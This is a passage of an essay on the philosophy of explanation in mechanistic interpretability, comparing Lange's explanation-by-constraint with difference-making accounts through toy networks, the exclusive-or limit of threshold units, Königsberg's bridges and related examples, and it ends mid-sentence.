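# Difference-making and mathematical explanation in mechanistic interpretability

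## The question and the terms it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts and their interactions. A neural network is a large calculation that takes in numbers representing an image, a sentence or a sum, multiplies and adds them in many steps, and produces numbers representing an answer. Training sets the multipliers, called weights. Since every step is a mathematical operation, researchers often explain a network's behaviour by citing mathematics, such as a trigonometric identity that the weights implement. Such an explanation may show which factors make a difference to the answer, or it may show only that the answer had to follow. The distinction between the two is an old problem in the philosophy of science, where the usual examples are flagpoles and barometers.

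### A network that cancels one of its inputs

The problem already arises in a toy network, an invented example small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two internal units, h1 and h2, and one output, y:

h1 = x1 + x2

h2 = x2

y = h1 − h2

With x1 = 3 and x2 = 5, the internal units h1 and h2 take the values 8 and 5, and the output is 3. With x2 = 9, they take the values 12 and 9, and the output is still 3. The output stays the same because y = (x1 + x2) − x2 = x1, so x2 cancels whatever its value. But if we run the network on the original input and overwrite h2 with 9 while keeping h1 at 8, the output becomes 8 − 9 = −1. The input x2 therefore makes no difference to the output, although h2, the unit that carries it, does.

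| Run | x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| x2 changed | 3 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| x1 changed | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| h2 overwritten with 9 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| h2 overwritten with 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Philosophers call the fact to be explained the *explanandum*. In work on neural networks it is usually an output or a pattern in the outputs. A factor is a *difference-maker* if the explanandum would have been different had the factor been different in some specified way. The difference-makers therefore depend on the explanandum. If the question is why y is 3, x1 is a difference-maker and x2 is not. If the question is why y stays the same when x2 varies, x1 is not a difference-maker either, because the cancellation happens at every value of x1. The weights are difference-makers for this second question. If the third equation were y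 = h1 − 0.5 × h2, the output would rise from 5.5 to 7.5 as x2 went from 5 to 9.

An *activation* is the number that a part of the network computes for a given input, or a list of numbers (a vector) if the part has several units. Overwriting h2 is an *intervention*, which means setting a variable to a chosen value and cutting its dependence on whatever normally determines it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes such a change as "surgical", meaning that it can affect the outcome only through that variable. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's simple version, which philosophers have since refined with further conditions, an intervention replaces the variable's equation with a constant and leaves every other equation alone. In the toy network, h2 = x2 becomes h2 = 9 and the other two equations stay the same.

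Setting a value differs from observing it. Someone who observes that h2 is 9 during an ordinary run with x1 = 3 can infer that x2 is 9, h1 is 12 and the output is 3. Setting h2 to 9 on the original input instead makes the output −1.

*Ablation* is an intervention that removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to an average, to see what changes. Setting h2 to zero gives an output of 8. If 5 and 9 are equally common values of x2, the average of h2 is 7, and setting h2 to 7 gives an output of 1. The measured effect of "removing" h2 therefore depends a lot on the value that replaces it. Neither result is enough to conclude that the output depends on x2.

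The claims that x2 is idle and that h2 is not are consistent because they hold different things fixed. The input x2 reaches the output through h1, which adds it, and through h2, which subtracts it. *Metaphysics of Causation*, a survey of philosophical theories of causation, distinguishes total causes from contributing causes. Here x2 is a contributing cause along each route, but it is not a total cause because its two contributions sum to zero. Changing h2 while holding h1 fixed does change the output.

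Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" sometimes for an internal component of a network and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. In this report, a *feature* is a property of the input or of an intermediate result that activations encode. Early researchers on image networks looked for features in single units, and many researchers now look for them in directions in the space of activations. In the toy network, that space is a plane with axes h1 and h2. Raising x2 by one raises both activations by one, so x2 corresponds to the diagonal direction (1, 1). The output is the gap between the two activations, which stays constant along that diagonal because the equal increases cancel.

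The geometry also makes it unclear what the intervention changed. The overwritten state, with h1 at 8 and h2 at 9, is the same state that the network reaches on the input x1 = −1, x2 = 9. One researcher could say that the intervention changed the unit that carries x2, while another could say that it changed the value of x1 that the pair of units encodes.

### Proved and observed regularities

A *mathematical regularity* is a pattern in a network's behaviour or weights that a formula describes. Some regularities follow from the equations. One is y = x1, which holds for every pair of numbers, including pairs nobody has tried.

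Other regularities only fit the cases people have observed. Suppose a researcher tests the toy network on three inputs, (3, 5), (4, 6) and (7, 9), without seeing its equations. The outputs are 3, 4 and 7. The formula y = x2 − 2 fits all three, because x2 happened to exceed x1 by 2 each time. But on the input (3, 9), the formula predicts 7 and the network gives 3.

Research on machine learning has both sorts. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, discusses a theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues about statistical definitions of fairness. Outside special cases, such as groups with equal base rates, no system can at once give two groups the same chance of a positive prediction, the same true positive rate and the same true negative rate. This holds for any predictor, however it was built. Buijsman also discusses a pattern that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby observed in deep networks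 during training. The networks at first stored more and more information about their inputs, then discarded the part that did not help prediction. This is a finding about the networks they studied, and it does not by itself rule out a network that learns well without the later phase.

A proof ensures that the formula will not fail on the next input, but it does not settle what would happen under an intervention. *Causation and Manipulability* gives a general example with two systems of equations. The first is Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V. Substituting the equation for Y into the equation for Z gives the second, which keeps Y = aX + U but has Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V. The two systems have the same solutions, so passive observation could not tell them apart. Read as causal claims, they conflict, because an intervention on Y changes Z in the first system but not in the second.

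The toy network is a special case. Let X be x2, Y be h2 and Z be the output, with h1 written in terms of the inputs. Then a = 1, b = 1 and c = −1, so d = 0. The rewritten system is the formula y = x1, which gives the correct output for every input and does not include h2.

According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in data. By that measure, y = x1 is nearly ideal, since it replaces three equations with one and loses no accuracy on any input. But it leaves out the internal unit whose alteration turned 3 into −1.

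### Why a derivation need not explain

The most influential theory of scientific explanation in the mid-twentieth century was the deductive-nomological model, which the philosopher Carl Hempel developed in greatest detail. On this model, we explain a fact by deducing it from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the deduction needs. The explanation works by showing that the fact was to be expected.

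The standard counterexample is a flagpole. Given the pole's height h and the angle θ of the sun above the horizon, the laws of optics yield the length of the shadow, s = h / tan θ. A 10-metre pole with the sun at 45 degrees casts a 10-metre shadow, and the derivation seems to explain the shadow's length. But the formula can be rearranged as h = s × tan θ, so one can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle. That deduction meets all of Hempel's conditions, yet almost nobody would accept it as an explanation of the pole's height. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* reports the philosopher Wesley Salmon's diagnosis that the pole causes the shadow, not the other way round. Interventions show this asymmetry. Sawing the pole in half halves the shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its far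 end doesn't change the pole's height.

A derivation can also go wrong by including something irrelevant. Salmon's example is John Jones, who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes them becomes pregnant, so it follows that Jones will not. The premises are true and the logic is sound, but the pills make no difference to whether Jones becomes pregnant.

Both faults appear in the toy network. From y = 3 and the three equations, one can deduce that x1 was 3, though the output did not produce the input. It is also true that whenever x1 is 3 and x2 is 5, the output is 3, but someone who explains the output by citing this generalisation includes x2, which is as irrelevant as Jones's pills.

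Later theories of explanation largely tried to say what must be added to a derivation to make it explanatory, or what should replace it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes two that rely on difference-making. James Woodward holds that an explanation must answer what-if questions about how the explanandum would have changed had the cited factors been different. Jones's pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. Michael Strevens starts from a deduction that follows the causal influences on an event. He removes each premise the deduction can do without, or replaces it with a weaker one that still suffices, and counts what remains as difference-makers.

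Both procedures discard x2 from the explanation of y = 3, but they may treat the internal units differently. Woodward's questions have separate answers for h1 and h2, whereas Strevens's weakening, applied to the toy network, seems to leave only the fact that h1 exceeds h2 by 3.

The limits of derivation matter especially for neural networks, because their outputs are so easy to derive. Anyone who has the weights and the input can calculate a deterministic network's output step by step. If a derivation were enough for an explanation, the weights would already explain everything the network does. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, accept that a language model could in principle be described completely as one enormous composite function, but they hold that this description would not, on its own, explain the model's behaviour in specific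 contexts.

### Why interpretability researchers speak of causes

Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain a neural network better than its file of weights does. A common first step is circuit discovery, which *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes as finding a minimal part of the network's computation that is responsible for a specific behaviour. Researchers then interpret what that part does. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe a language model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". One component locates an earlier "A", another picks out the letter that followed it, and together they account for the prediction.

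The causal language comes partly from the name. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace "mechanistic" to causal mechanisms, the functions in a causal model that turn causes into effects. They find four meanings for the term, the narrowest of which requires a causal claim. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of the field requires its explanations to be causal-mechanistic, meaning that they follow the process from cause to effect without unexplained gaps.

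The better reason is methodological. A researcher can train a probe, a small separate program, to read some property off a network's activations. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, one might work out the word from the ripples, but that would not show that the pond uses it. To find out whether a network uses what its activations encode, researchers intervene on the activations, by ablating them or copying in activations from another input, and observe the output. In the toy network, a probe could read x2 from h2 without error. An intervention on h2 would also show that the output depends on h2. A further test, on the input itself, would be needed to show that the output ignores x2.

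Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that current research rarely mentions causality, and that many papers call any inspection of a network's internals "mechanistic". So the label is weak evidence that a paper has tested a causal claim.

### Two questions and four positions

One part of the question about mathematical explanation is whether the mathematical regularities that researchers cite to explain an output include any difference-makers. The formula y = x1 includes one, the input x1, but omits another, the unit h2.

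The other part of the question is whether difference-makers in a network make a difference in the same sense as physical causes do. Subtraction is enough to show that h2 = 9 would give −1. This is *counterfactual dependence*, which means that changing one thing would change another, whether or not the relation is causal. When a computer runs the toy network, however, part of its memory holds the value of h2, and overwriting that memory is a physical act, just as sawing through a flagpole is.

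Four positions have formed around these questions:

- Mathematics explains by constraint: on the account of the philosopher Marc Lange, an explanation can work by showing that the outcome was necessary in a stronger sense than causal laws could make it.
- Mathematics explains by revealing difference-makers: a piece of mathematics is explanatory when it shows which changes would have altered the outcome.
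- Networks are mathematical objects: outputs depend on inputs and weights, but strictly speaking nothing in the network causes anything.
- Networks are causal systems: changing an activation is an experiment on a cause, and a good explanation predicts how such experiments turn out, a standard that the theory of causal abstraction makes precise.

The positions on constraint and difference-makers are answers to the first part of the question, and those on the nature of networks are answers to the second, so a person can hold one of each. Buijsman, for example, denies that a machine learning system contains causes, strictly speaking, but still explains its outputs by what they counterfactually depend on. He also accepts that some explanations of such systems work by constraint.

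## Mathematical constraints as explanations

Some explanations of physical events seem to depend more heavily on mathematics than the explanation of a flagpole's shadow does. They cite a *constraint*, a fact that limits what any cause could bring about. In *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, Lange (2013) examines *distinctively mathematical explanations*, which show that a non-mathematical fact is mathematically necessary, given the setup. He argues that they are genuine explanations and that they do not work by describing causes. If he is right, a good explanation of a neural network's behaviour need not identify anything inside the network that made the difference.

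### Strawberries and bridges

Lange's simplest example is a mother who tries to divide 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by 3. The same fact explains why nobody has ever shared 23 whole strawberries equally among three people.

She could have failed for other reasons, such as the children snatching the fruit before she finished. That would explain the failure, but a second attempt might have succeeded, whereas no attempt can succeed with 23 strawberries.

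In 1735 the mathematician Leonhard Euler considered whether anyone could walk through Königsberg and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. The bridges joined four areas of land, one with five bridges and the others with three each. A walker who passes through an area uses two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. So every area needs an even number of bridges, except possibly the areas where the walk starts and ends. At most two areas can have an odd number, and in Königsberg all four did. Nobody ever completed the walk because the layout made it impossible. Lange contrasts this explanation with hypothetical ordinary causal ones, such as a gunman shooting at anyone who approached a certain bridge.

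Both explanations rely on a mathematical fact together with contingent facts, such as the number of children or the layout of the bridges. According to Lange, whoever asks the question takes these contingent facts for granted, because they define the task. For example, someone who asks why the walk always failed is asking about that arrangement of bridges.

The mathematical fact is more necessary than any causal law. Lange compares degrees of necessity by asking what would still have been true if other things had been different. If gravity had weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, Newton's second law, which relates force to acceleration, would still have held, so it is more necessary than the law of gravity. Mathematics is more necessary still, since 23 would not have been divisible by 3 even if Newton's second law had been false.

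### Why Lange calls these explanations non-causal

Many causal explanations use mathematics, but Lange does not count them as distinctively mathematical. For example, physicists can explain the strength of the electric field near a long charged wire by integrating the contributions from every segment of the wire. The value of the integral is a mathematical fact, but the explanation works by describing what produces the field and how the contributions combine.

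Lange accepts that distinctively mathematical explanations can cite causes. The number of strawberries was a cause of the mother's failure, since with 24 she would have succeeded. In this report's terms, the number is a difference-maker. But he claims that it helps to explain her failure by making success mathematically impossible, and that its also being a cause adds nothing to the explanation. 23 things would not form three equal groups even in a world without causal processes.

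The explanations seem to depend on facts about causal powers, such as that strawberries do not multiply when someone hands them out and that bridges do not vanish when people cross other bridges. Lange answers that the question already assumes these facts. If a bridge had collapsed during the walk before the walker reached it, and she had crossed the remaining six, nobody would say that she had crossed the bridges of Königsberg.

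His best argument for the value of these explanations comes from the double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Two angles describe its position, α for the upper arm and β for the lower. In its simple form it has exactly four positions in which it will stay at rest if someone places it there, because each arm can point straight down or straight up. One can derive this from the forces. If the weights have masses m and M and the arms have lengths L and K, the potential energy is

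U = −mgL cos α − Mg(L cos α + K cos β),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The pendulum can rest where the slope of U is zero with respect to both angles. That requires sin α = 0 and sin β = 0, which gives the four positions. Lange classes this as a causal explanation.

Another derivation does not use the particular forces. Each angle returns to its starting value after a full turn, so the possible positions form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. For a suitably smooth energy function on a torus, the number of minima minus the number of saddle points plus the number of maxima equals zero. The function has at least one minimum and one maximum, so it has at least two saddle points, which gives at least four resting positions. The result also covers double pendulums with lopsided weights or attached springs, although their resting positions are different. The derivation does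 use Newton's second law, but Lange regards that law as part of the framework within which any force must act.

A simple double pendulum and one with springs both have at least four resting positions. Someone could prove this by calculating the positions for each pendulum separately. Lange says that this proof would wrongly make the fact look like a coincidence, because it would leave out the feature that the two pendulums share. Only the argument from the torus explains why both have at least four resting positions.

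In *Because Without Cause*, Lange counts distinctively mathematical explanations as one kind of explanation by constraint. Explanations in physics that appeal to symmetry are another kind. For example, the conservation of energy follows from a requirement that the laws of nature be the same at all times. Such a requirement limits which laws there could be without describing any particular cause.

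### A task that no single unit can learn

The same kind of explanation is available for a classic limitation of neural networks. A *threshold unit* is one of the simplest networks there is. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. With two inputs it outputs 1 when w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + b > 0. *Exclusive-or* is the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. To compute it, a threshold unit would have to meet four conditions:

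| x1 | x2 | Exclusive-or | Condition on the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w1 + b > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w2 + b > 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the first two conditions gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. Adding the last two gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no choice of weights and bias satisfies all the conditions.

Suppose a researcher trains a thousand threshold units on exclusive-or, each from different random starting weights, and every unit gets at least one of the four cases wrong. She could derive each unit's error from its weights, but a thousand correct derivations would not explain why all the units failed. The proof that no single threshold unit can compute exclusive-or does explain this, much as the torus does for the pendulums. It also shows that a better training method, more time or weights chosen by hand would not have helped.

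The proof does not attribute the failure to any particular weight. Suppose a unit has w1 = 1, w2 = 1 and b = −0.5. It is right on three inputs but outputs 1 on (1, 1), where it should output 0. Changing w2 to −1 corrects that error, since the total falls from 1.5 to −0.5, but the unit now outputs 0 on (0, 1), where it should output 1. So w2 is a difference-maker for the error on (1, 1), but not for whether the unit fails on some input. The same is true of w1 and b, whether changed singly or together.

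No single input is responsible for the failure either. A unit can satisfy any three of the four conditions, so the contradiction arises only from all four together. Similarly, removing any one of Königsberg's seven bridges would have left only two areas with an odd number of bridges and made the walk possible.

The structure of the network does make a difference, since two threshold units feeding a third can compute exclusive-or. Let h1 output 1 when at least one input is 1, using weights of 1 and a bias of −0.5. Let h2 output 1 only when both inputs are 1, using the same weights and a bias of −1.5. The last unit outputs 1 when h1 − h2 − 0.5 > 0, which happens when exactly one input is 1. The restriction to a single unit is therefore a difference-maker that the question presupposes, like the number of strawberries in Lange's explanation.

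In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) considers theoretical explanations of machine learning under-explored, including those about which functions a type of model can represent. He also points out that a request for an explanation can contrast two models instead of two inputs. The exclusive-or proof answers such a request by showing why single units fail where larger networks can succeed.

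Lange's treatment of presuppositions also applies here. If a memory fault changed w2 from 1 to −1 partway through a test, the computer might print all four correct answers. That would not mean a single threshold unit had computed exclusive-or, because two different units would have produced the answers. The explanation can leave out the physics of computer memory because the question presupposes that the weights stay the same during the test.

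Whether a proof works as an explanation depends on which fact it is supposed to explain. Lange makes this point about cicadas whose life cycles last a prime number of years. One hypothesis is that natural selection favoured prime cycles because they coincide less often with the cycles of predators. This explanation of why cicadas have prime cycles is causal, because it describes a history of selection. Only the narrower fact that cicadas with prime cycles tend to suffer less from predators with periodic cycles has a distinctively mathematical explanation. Similarly, the exclusive-or proof explains why no training run produced a unit that got every case right, but not why a given run ended with the error on (1, 1) instead of (0, 1). Explaining that requires the starting weights and the course of training.

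### Reversing the argument

The best-known objection to Lange's account is a new version of the flagpole problem. Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, argue that each of his examples has a reversed counterpart that fits his account but explains nothing. Suppose a mother has shared her strawberries equally among her three children. It follows that she did not start with 23, because 23 is not divisible by 3. This uses the same mathematics as Lange's original example, but the equal shares do not explain how many strawberries she started with. If anything, the number she started with explains the equal shares.

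The inference can be reversed in the bridge example too. If someone has crossed every bridge in a city exactly once in a single walk, then either none or two of the city's areas have an odd number of bridges. The walk is evidence about the layout, but the builders' decisions explain the layout.

The exclusive-or explanation can also be reversed. One could say that a network is not a single threshold unit because it computes exclusive-or, which no single threshold unit can do. This reasoning would be a good way to learn about a network whose structure was hidden, but it would not explain why the network has more than one unit. The network presumably has more than one because someone built it that way.

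Craver and Povich conclude that an explanation's force cannot come from necessity alone, because the mathematical fact is equally necessary in both directions, yet only one direction explains. They think the direction comes from ordinary facts about the world, such as what causes what or what is made of what, and that Lange's examples rely on these facts implicitly. But they also hold that every mechanism has to operate within the limits of what is mathematically possible, and that a full explanation of a mechanism may have to mention those limits.

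### How far Lange's reply succeeds

Lange replied in 2018 by returning to what the why-question presupposes. As Povich reports in *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* (2020), Lange argues that in a genuine case people understand the empirical fact to be part of what makes the task or arrangement the one in question, while in a reversal they do not. For example, having 23 strawberries and three children is part of the mother's task, but having shared the strawberries equally is not part of what it is to have a pile of strawberries.

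Lange already used this condition in his original paper to exclude a bad explanation of why planets have roughly elliptical orbits. An ellipse is a curve on which the distances to two fixed points always add up to the same total. The bad explanation is that planetary orbits have this property, and any curve with this property is an ellipse. Lange rejects it because having the property is not part of what it is to be a planetary orbit.

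Craver and Povich had anticipated this defence. They observe that one can usually rewrite a question so that it presupposes the awkward fact. Another of Lange's examples is the trefoil knot, which nobody can undo without cutting the string. In the reversed version, someone asks why there is no trefoil knot in a shoelace and is told that its owner, Terry, untied it. Asking instead why there is no trefoil knot in *the shoelace that Terry untied* makes the untying part of the arrangement. Lange would need a principled reason to say that being untied is not really part of that arrangement, while being knotted is part of the original one. Povich argues in a later paper that Lange has not supplied one. Povich thinks the reply blocks the reversals only by an apparently arbitrary stipulation, or by accepting that things have real essences regardless of how anyone understands them.

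Other philosophers have tried to solve the problem of explanatory direction differently. Holmes (2021), in *Distinctively mathematical explanation and the problem of directionality*, offers a "quasi-erotetic" solution (erotetic logic is the logic of questions), while *The Narrow Ontic Counterfactual Account of Distinctively Mathematical Explanation* (2021) relies on counterfactual dependence.

Lange's reply gives the right result for his own examples, but it seems to depend on what people already know about them. In the exclusive-or case, it is easy to say which facts belong to the setup. A researcher fixes the number of units, training adjusts the weights, and then the network succeeds or fails. That order is a fact about how people build and train networks, the kind of fact that Craver and Povich say the explanation needs. The objection therefore considerably weakens the claim that mathematical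 necessity explains the failure on its own. It weakens the exclusive-or explanation much less, which runs in the right direction and remains the best answer to why every unit failed.

A related difficulty is more serious for neural networks. Craver and Povich point out that even the flagpole explanation can be made to look distinctively mathematical. If the question presupposes the pole's height, the sun's angle and the straight path of light, only trigonometry remains to explain the shadow's length. Similarly, if the question presupposes a deterministic network's weights and input, every step-by-step calculation of the output would count as a distinctively mathematical explanation, however little understanding it gave. Lange (2025), in *Defending “Distinctively Mathematical” Scientific Explanations*, rejects a similar charge from other critics, that his account makes these explanations too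 common to teach anything about explanation.

A sensible way to separate the cases is by how much the question presupposes. The exclusive-or proof assumes a type of unit and a task, and it holds for every setting of the weights. A calculation of one output assumes the value of every weight that affects that output. Unlike the calculation, the proof also connects many failures that would otherwise look unrelated. This is a difference of degree, and Lange accepts that context and degree affect which non-causal explanations count as distinctively mathematical.

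### Explaining without identifying a responsible feature

The theorem about fairness measures that Buijsman discusses has the same general form as the exclusive-or proof, since it rules out a combination of results for any predictor. Such explanations matter to interpretability because they can succeed without mentioning any features. The exclusive-or proof applies to a unit regardless of what its activation encodes or what its inputs represent, whether two pixels or the answers to two questions on a form.

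The proof fully explains why none of an engineer's units learned the task, and it is useful because it gives her reason to stop adjusting the training and add more units. It explains almost nothing about why one particular unit outputs 1 on (1, 1), since it guarantees that the unit makes some error but not this one. To explain that output, someone would have to look at the unit's weights, find that they add up to 1.5 with the bias included, and work out which changes would bring the total to zero or below.

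On Lange's account, an explanation by constraint need not identify a difference-maker among the features. If it identifies none, that is not evidence that the features make no difference. In the unit with both weights at 1, changing either input alone from 1 to 0 leaves the output at 1, but changing both brings it to 0. The impossibility proof is correct for that unit, but it does not show these effects.

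## Mathematics as a guide to difference-makers

Many philosophers accept Lange's examples but reject his account of why they explain. They think the explanation of the failed walks through Königsberg works like an ordinary causal explanation, by showing what the outcome depends on. If they are right, a mathematical explanation of a network's behaviour should identify difference-makers, and one that identifies none is at best incomplete.

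### What-if questions without interventions

Woodward first developed his what-if theory for causal explanations. One example is the simple pendulum, whose period T depends on its length l and the acceleration due to gravity g:

T ≈ 2π √(l / g)

A pendulum one metre long takes about two seconds to swing there and back. On the theory as Jansson and Saatsi (2019) present it in *Explanatory Abstractions*, the formula for the period explains this because it gives the right period for the actual length and would still give the right period if someone intervened to change the length. Shortening the cord to 25 centimetres, for example, would reduce the period to about one second. *The Problem of Extra-Mathematical Explanation* credits the theory with making sense of why people value causal explanations, since knowing what depends on what helps them control their surroundings.

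Woodward remarked in passing that the theory might extend beyond causes, and he and others have since tried to extend it. They keep the what-if questions but no longer require that an intervention could bring about the change. Jäntgen, in *Facing Asymmetry*, sets out the theory they have in common. A factor X explains why Y has its actual value if three conditions hold:

- The statements about X and Y are at least approximately true.
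- The relationship between X and Y gives Y's actual value when X has its actual value.
- The relationship also correctly describes how Y would change under at least some changes in X.

The philosopher Alexander Reutlinger adds that the explanandum must follow deductively from whatever explains it.

Kleiber's law shows why some philosophers want to drop interventions. In many kinds of organism, the resting metabolic rate is proportional to body mass raised to the power 3/4. Biologists have derived this exponent from a model of the networks, such as blood vessels, that distribute resources through a body and branch in a similar way at every scale. For an organism with d dimensions, the model gives an exponent of d / (d + 1), which is 3/4 for three dimensions and would be 2/3 for two. As Jäntgen reports, Juha Saatsi and Mark Pexton argue that the derivation explains the exponent because it shows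 how the exponent depends on the number of dimensions, but they cannot make sense of an intervention that would change that number.

Povich's example is a liquid crystal, which flows like a liquid although its molecules line up as in a solid. This behaviour depends on the rod-like shape of the molecules. Povich does not consider this dependence causal, because it holds between a whole and its parts, but knowing about it still lets us say how the substance would behave if its molecules had another shape.

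### Adding a bridge to Königsberg

If Königsberg had built an eighth bridge between the area with five bridges and one of the areas with three, the four areas would have had six, four, three and three bridges. Someone could then have crossed every bridge exactly once by starting in one of the areas with three bridges and finishing in the other. With a ninth bridge between those two areas, every number would have been even, and the walker could have finished where she started. Widening or repaving the existing bridges would have changed nothing. All these results follow from Euler's theorem, so on a counterfactual account the theorem explains the failed walks by showing that they depended on the layout.

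Jansson and Saatsi use a restricted version of this example to argue against Lange. They consider only layouts with four connected areas and at most two bridges between any two of them. In these layouts, a round trip that crosses every bridge exactly once is possible if and only if each area has an even number of bridges. Because there are finitely many such layouts, the king's servants could establish this rule without any graph theory, for example by trying routes on miniature models. They could then tell the king that his city has no such round trip because some areas have an odd number of bridges, and that it would have one if every area had an even number.

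Jansson and Saatsi regard this as a genuine but shallow explanation. Neither the servants' rule nor Euler's theorem depends on what the bridges are made of or on the particular laws of physics, so that independence cannot explain why Euler's theorem is deeper. Jansson and Saatsi attribute its greater depth entirely to the number of what-if questions it answers. The theorem answers more of them because it also covers cities with a fifth area or a third bridge between the same two areas.

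That comparison leaves out another difference. Euler's argument shows that even numbers matter because each visit to an area uses two bridges, whereas the servants know only that the rule holds in every case. Jansson and Saatsi acknowledge that the rule raises the question of why it is true. But if answering that question provides part of the extra depth, the number of what-if questions does not account for all of that depth.

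Their argument about the strawberries raises a similar issue. Someone who knows only that the mother's attempt had to fail, and not what would have made it succeed, may not have an explanation at all. Someone who also knows that 24 strawberries would have worked has a thin explanation, and someone who knows that only multiples of three can be shared equally among three children has a good one. The failure is equally independent of the laws of physics in all three cases, so the improvement must come from knowing more about what the failure depends on.

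I would question the first step, though more mildly than Lange might. Someone who learns that no attempt could have worked knows that patience or steadier hands would not have helped, and that seems to be some understanding of the failure. But the later steps show that information about dependence improves an explanation.

Lange's best example, the double pendulum, also fits the counterfactual account. Suppose the system had been a single pendulum on a rigid rod, free to swing in every direction. Its possible positions would form a sphere instead of a torus. On a sphere, the number of minima minus the number of saddle points plus the number of maxima is two, so the theorem guarantees only two resting positions. In the simple case, the pendulum has exactly two, straight down and straight up. The torus is therefore a difference-maker for the guarantee of four. This is compatible with Lange's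 observation that separate calculations miss what the double pendulums share, because the guarantee depends on that shared feature.

### Strevens's procedure

Strevens finds difference-makers by removing details from a causal account. Take the threshold unit from the previous section with two weights of 1 and a bias of −0.5, which wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. His procedure would run as follows:

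1. Start with true statements from which the outcome follows, where the deduction traces the causal process that produced it. Here they might give the inputs, the weights, the bias, the rule that the unit outputs 1 when its total is above zero, and the colour of the computer.
2. Remove any statement that the deduction does not need. The colour of the computer goes.
3. Make the remaining statements less specific, as long as the outcome still follows. The exact inputs, weights and bias give way to the statement that the total was above zero.
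4. Count what remains as the difference-makers, which here are the unit's rule and the fact that its total was above zero.

Strevens limits the third step by requiring what he calls cohesion, which means that a weakened statement can't combine unrelated causal processes. Without this requirement, one could replace "the total was above zero" with "the total was above zero or someone tampered with the screen", which is more general but explains less.

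We can apply the procedure to one failed walk through Königsberg by removing details about the walker's shoes, speed and route, leaving only the rules of the walk and the fact that more than two areas had an odd number of bridges.

No theorem appears among the difference-makers in either example. Strevens holds that mathematics helps people grasp what an outcome depends on, without being one of the things it depends on. Arithmetic makes it easy to see that countless other weights would have given the threshold unit the same output. Theorems can also be left out on logical grounds. A mathematical truth holds in every possible situation, so if a set of premises guarantees the outcome, it still does after the theorem is removed.

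*Mathematics and Explanatory Generality* defends a similar view, that mathematics contributes to an explanation's generality only by making physical dependencies easier to grasp and reason about. The example of the king's servants supports this view, since they discover the same dependence as Euler within their limited range of layouts. For a threshold unit, however, a search could not replace the proof, because the unit has infinitely many possible weights. Mathematics may still be only a means of finding the dependence, but here people have no practical substitute for it.

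### What makes exclusive-or learnable

Both approaches can explain why no single threshold unit can learn exclusive-or. The counterfactual approach explains the failure by identifying changes that would have made success possible. One candidate is adding a *hidden layer*, a set of units between the inputs and the output unit.

| Change to the setup | Could some choice of weights now succeed? |
|---|---|
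| Different starting weights or longer training | No |
| A hidden layer of two units that only add and multiply by weights | No |
| A hidden layer of two threshold units | Yes |
| A third input equal to x1 × x2 | Yes |
| A different task: output 1 only when both inputs are 1 | Yes |

The second row shows why "having a hidden layer" describes the difference-maker slightly too broadly. Suppose the hidden units compute h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2, and the output unit's total is 3h1 + 2h2 − 1. Substituting gives 5x1 + x2 − 1, which a single threshold unit could compute. Any other weights also reduce to a single weighted sum, so the contradiction in the original proof still follows. A hidden layer helps only if its units do more than form weighted sums, such as applying a threshold.

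The third input helps because it lets the output unit treat the case of two 1s separately. With weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a bias of −0.5, the total is 0.5 when exactly one input is 1, and −0.5 otherwise.

Applying Strevens's procedure to one unit's training record leads to the same conclusion. The record includes the starting weights, each update and the final weights. From these one can derive the unit's four outputs, at least one of which is wrong. The failure still follows if "these weights" is replaced with "some weights or other", so the procedure removes the exact weights. It replaces the restriction to a single unit with the weaker statement that the output depends only on whether one weighted sum of x1 and x2, plus a constant, is above zero. That statement also covers the networks in the second row of the table.

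The impossibility proof provides only part of this explanation. It shows that changing the weights cannot help, but not that a threshold hidden layer can. Showing that requires constructing a network that works, as in the previous section. Together, the two results identify the difference-maker.

### Supposing that a theorem were false

The examples so far changed bridges, strawberries, pendulums and networks but kept the mathematics fixed. In *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017) argue that mathematical facts can be difference-makers too. They apply this to the North American cicadas with life cycles of 13 or 17 years, both prime numbers. In the model they use, ecological conditions restrict the cycle to between 12 and 18 years. A cicada with a 14-year cycle would coincide with predators on cycles of 1, 2, 7 and 14 years, but one with a 13-year cycle coincides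 only with those on cycles of 1 and 13 years.

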